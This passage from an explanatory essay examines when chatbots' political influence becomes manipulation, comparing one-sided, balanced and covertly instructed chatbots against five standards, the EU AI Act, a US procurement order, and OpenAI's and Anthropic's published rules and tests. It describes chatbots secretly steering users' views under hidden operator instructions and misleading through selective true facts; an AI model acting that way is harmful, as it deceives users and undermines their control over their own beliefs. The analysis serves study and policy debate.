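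El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, avoid the problem of intention by defining manipulative outputs instead of manipulative agents. On their definition, an output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
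2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to undermine people's control over their own decisions, or the quality of those decisions.

Rationally persuasive outputs also meet the first condition, but they work through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good research on exercise and shame the client about her body in the same session.

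They also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation wrongs people even when it turns out well for them, because it doesn't respect their capacity to decide. Rational persuasion can be respectful and still end badly, as when someone is given good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it.

### Five standards applied to three chatbots

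People who judge political influence mostly appeal to one of five standards. They reach different verdicts on the three chatbots.

| Standard | One-sided chatbot | Balanced chatbot | Secret chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Truth of each statement | Passes | Can pass | Can pass |
| Fair procedure | Fails, unless the other side gets a hearing | Passes | Fails |
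| Appeal to the person's reasoning | Arguable | Arguable | Depends on its arguments |
| Disclosure and later endorsement | Passes if it declares its side | Disclosure doesn't help; endorsement is doubtful | Fails on disclosure; may pass on endorsement |

The best argument for neutrality is that reasonable people disagree about politics, nobody can be sure which view is right, and a company serving millions of people should let them decide for themselves. This is convincing for disputes about values. But the balanced chatbot is also neutral between the two sides on vaccines, and a parent could easily come away thinking that scientists are evenly divided.

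Requiring chatbots to be truthful is appealing because outsiders can check whether a claim is true, and people who want different things can still agree on the answer. But a chatbot can meet this standard and still mislead people. The balanced chatbot may say nothing false, since it is true that some campaigners blame vaccines for autism. The one-sided chatbot also says only true things, and some arithmetic shows how misleading they can be.

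Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that lower fares would pay for themselves. The chatbot gives her five independent facts, each of which she would be twice as likely to come across if lower fares would pay for themselves than if they wouldn't. If she takes the facts for a fair sample, her odds go from 1:1 to 2⁵ = 32:1, making her 97% sure. But a chatbot with instructions to argue for lower fares could probably have found five such facts whether or not lower fares would pay for themselves, because the research on any large policy contains some. If she knew that, she should stay close to 50%. So a standard of truth has to cover the overall impression as well as each sentence, and the overall impression is much harder to check.

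Defenders of a fair procedure point out that people who will never agree on a result can often agree on how to reach it. Deliberative polls rest on this idea, and so do trials, where each lawyer is openly one-sided but the other side has a lawyer too. The one-sided chatbot would be acceptable in such a setting, but most people who ask a chatbot about rail fares don't go on to consult one that argues the other side. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, add that where people have unequal power and disagree deeply, AI should not replace fair and transparent ways of making decisions. They would keep models out of formal decisions and use them to strengthen public discussion, which leaves open how a chatbot should behave in that discussion.

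The usual view in bioethics is that rational persuasion is always permissible, because it treats people as able to weigh evidence. The one-sided chatbot's influence seems legitimate by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, since it offers relevant facts, but it may be manipulative on Noggle's account, since it draws attention away from equally important facts. The secret chatbot is even harder to classify. If its arguments for the carbon tax are good, the user has reasoned her way to her view, although someone else chose the material.

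Disclosure deals with that directly. A user who knows that an operator wants her to support the tax can take that into account or use another chatbot. In the experiments with warnings, people did take it into account, but much of the persuasive effect remained.

The other half of this standard, later endorsement, lets the person judge for herself. Her opinion straight after the conversation isn't enough, because people whom a chatbot had talked into a conspiracy theory rated the chatbot as more informative than did people it had talked out of one. She would need to know what the chatbot left out and who gave it instructions. Even then, she might approve of the carbon tax but object to how she came to support it.

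Her objection would be reasonable. In an example from the Stanford entry, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend probably did the right thing on balance, but an honest way of helping would have been better. The operator of the secret chatbot has an honest alternative, which is to argue for the tax openly. In the field experiment on basic income, open argument also worked about ten times as well as covert argument, though only on people who were paid to hear it.

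A disclosure standard therefore explains what is wrong with the secret chatbot and most of what is wrong with the one-sided one, but not the problem with the balanced one, which hides nothing. Requiring an accurate overall impression rules out the one-sided and balanced chatbots but may allow the secret one. A chatbot that met both standards would be hard to accuse of manipulation on a question of fact. On a question of value, such as whether to spend more on railways or hospitals, there may be no accurate picture to compare its answer with. People then have to rely on neutrality or a fair procedure.

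### Why full neutrality is impossible

Several of the researchers who tested slanted chatbots on city budgets have also argued, on philosophical and technical grounds, that no chatbot can be fully neutral (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*).

Neutrality itself favours some values, such as tolerance and civility, over others. The political spectrum has no neutral point, since a moderate view is also a political position. Silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that a chatbot was neutral, since its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. Models also learn from text and ratings produced by people with political views. Their replies vary, so a model that was neutral on average could still be biased in a particular conversation.

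These arguments are not equally strong. Neutrality could be possible even if nobody can confirm it. The argument about silence assumes that neutrality means having no effect on the balance between the sides, but it can mean other things. In *Political Liberalism*, from which the argument partly comes, John Rawls distinguishes neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he thought neutrality of effect was clearly impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably tilt the social climate. A company could still avoid aiming to help either side. So the argument rules out neutrality of effect and makes the other kinds a matter of degree, which is close to what Fisher and colleagues conclude.

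The fact that some slant is unavoidable also doesn't justify a company in slanting its chatbot on purpose. Defenders of nudges have similarly argued that because someone has to choose how to present a decision, choosing deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford entry gives a counterexample. Passengers on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

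Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to get closer to neutrality. They rate each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints, and how much control the user has.

| Approximation | What it involves | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user's control |
| Avoidance | It gives related information without answering | Clarity, user's control |
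| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It answers and labels the answer's bias | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone much the same answer, whoever asks | User's control |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares her leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer describes the model's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
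| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leanings are available | Safety, clarity |

Some kinds of neutrality conflict. Uniform neutrality means giving a conservative and a liberal the same answer, while reflective neutrality means giving each the answer that suits them. Models that shift towards a user's stated politics already do something like reflective neutrality, apparently without anyone having chosen it as a policy.

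Even cautious responses can be biased. A model that avoids a question about school budgets by stating that schools now get 30% may seem to endorse that figure. A model that refuses questions about only one party's politicians is biased overall, although each refusal looks neutral. When Fisher and colleagues assessed nine models on 7,314 political queries, refusals scored 100% on safety but poorly on usefulness.

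Reasonable pluralism is the natural choice for most political questions, and it could also produce the balanced chatbot. Fisher and colleagues warn of "both-sidesism", in which a weak view looks as credible as a strong one. Including only "reasonable" views is supposed to prevent this, but Rawls deliberately left the word vague, so someone at the company has to decide that opposition to a carbon tax is reasonable and the claim about vaccines is not. Excluding the vaccine claim is easy, but many other decisions will be harder.

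### What the law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI altogether. Its conditions closely follow a 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, and a system breaks the ban only if it meets all of them:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
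- It leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban protects people's reasoning only where a failure of reasoning causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It almost certainly does not cover the balanced chatbot, because nobody set out to deceive. It probably does not cover the one-sided chatbot either, unless a regulator argues that leaving out the other side is a deceptive technique. Hidden instructions might well count as such a technique. But a changed opinion about a carbon tax is not yet a decision, and if the user later votes for a policy that she would endorse on reflection, it is hard to say how the chatbot has harmed her.

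National authorities enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It is close to impossible to prove that a particular voter would have chosen differently, but the Act also covers effects on groups, so an authority could in principle rely on a randomised experiment. The Act also classes AI intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which means duties such as documentation and human oversight. A general chatbot that people ask about politics isn't obviously intended for that.

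The United States has instead used government purchasing. A presidential order of July 2025 barred "woke" AI from federal contracts, as Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* notes. The order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

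The order requires both truth and neutrality, with an exception for disclosure. The secret chatbot would violate it. The balanced one would meet the neutrality requirement but probably not the truth requirement. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it gives none from the right. This lends some support to the point by Fisher and colleagues that what looks neutral depends on a person's own views.

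Agencies enforce the order through contract terms, and a supplier that breaks them may have to pay for taking the system out of service. Suppliers can use documents such as system prompts and test results to show that they comply. But the order doesn't apply to the chatbots that the public uses, so a company could sell the government a neutral model while offering everyone else a slanted one.

### What developers require of their own models

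For most users, the company's own policy therefore matters more than the law. OpenAI sets out its policy in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announced that the document now rests on five values, including honesty and human agency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That puts OpenAI closest to the standard of appealing to a person's own reasoning.

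The revised text also rejects the best excuse for the secret chatbot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may raise things the user might later regret overlooking, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual view as a decision she has already made. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to itself in *our approach to the model spec*, writing that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society.

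The Model Spec is weakest on operators, the companies that build on OpenAI's models. Its "red lines", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, include a commitment not to allow the use of OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. They also include a commitment to be open about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but only in OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI encourages operators to be equally open but doesn't require it. Objectivity has had a weaker status than the ban on manipulation. In the February 2025 version, as listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an objective point of view was a default that users and operators could override, so an operator could have had a one-sided chatbot by asking for it.

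It is mostly up to OpenAI to check whether its models follow the Model Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. In 2025 OpenAI tested its models with loaded questions, such as one about "racist border militarization", to see if they would adopt the questioner's framing. It reported signs of political bias in under 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual replies, according to Briefly. That figure depends on what OpenAI counts as a sign of bias, and the studies of political lean described earlier found a good deal more.

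Outsiders have also tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models and found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 is now old, but the same method could be used on any new model. OpenAI has also asked members of the public to rank replies. About 80% of the time, they agreed with a model that applied the Model Spec. Asking the public goes a little way toward meeting the procedural standard, though OpenAI still decides what to do about the disagreements.

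Anthropic sets out its rules for Claude in a constitution, and published the current version in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. On politics, Anthropic asks Claude to be fair in the eyes of people across the spectrum, to keep its own opinions on contested issues to itself by default, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. That last condition deals with the balanced chatbot, because there is an empirical consensus that vaccines don't cause autism. Anthropic also prohibits techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It thus draws on four of the five standards and leaves Claude to weigh them. This is flexible, but it makes breaches harder to identify than they would be under fixed rules.

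Anthropic's published test covers only part of this. In November 2025 the company gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. Another model judged whether the two replies were equally thorough and engaged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97% and GPT-5 in 89%. Anthropic released the test so that others could repeat it, which is useful because the judge was Anthropic's own model.

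The test measures symmetry, not accuracy. A model that wrote equally polished essays for and against a link between vaccines and autism would get a perfect score. A good score also doesn't show how the model behaves when an operator has given it hidden instructions. Commercial chatbots, including Claude, nearly always argued the side Chen and colleagues assigned to them. Anyone who runs an openly available model can ignore both companies' policies. In Europe such an operator would still be subject to Article 5, but an authority would first have to discover the instructions and then show that they had caused significant harm or were reasonably likely to.
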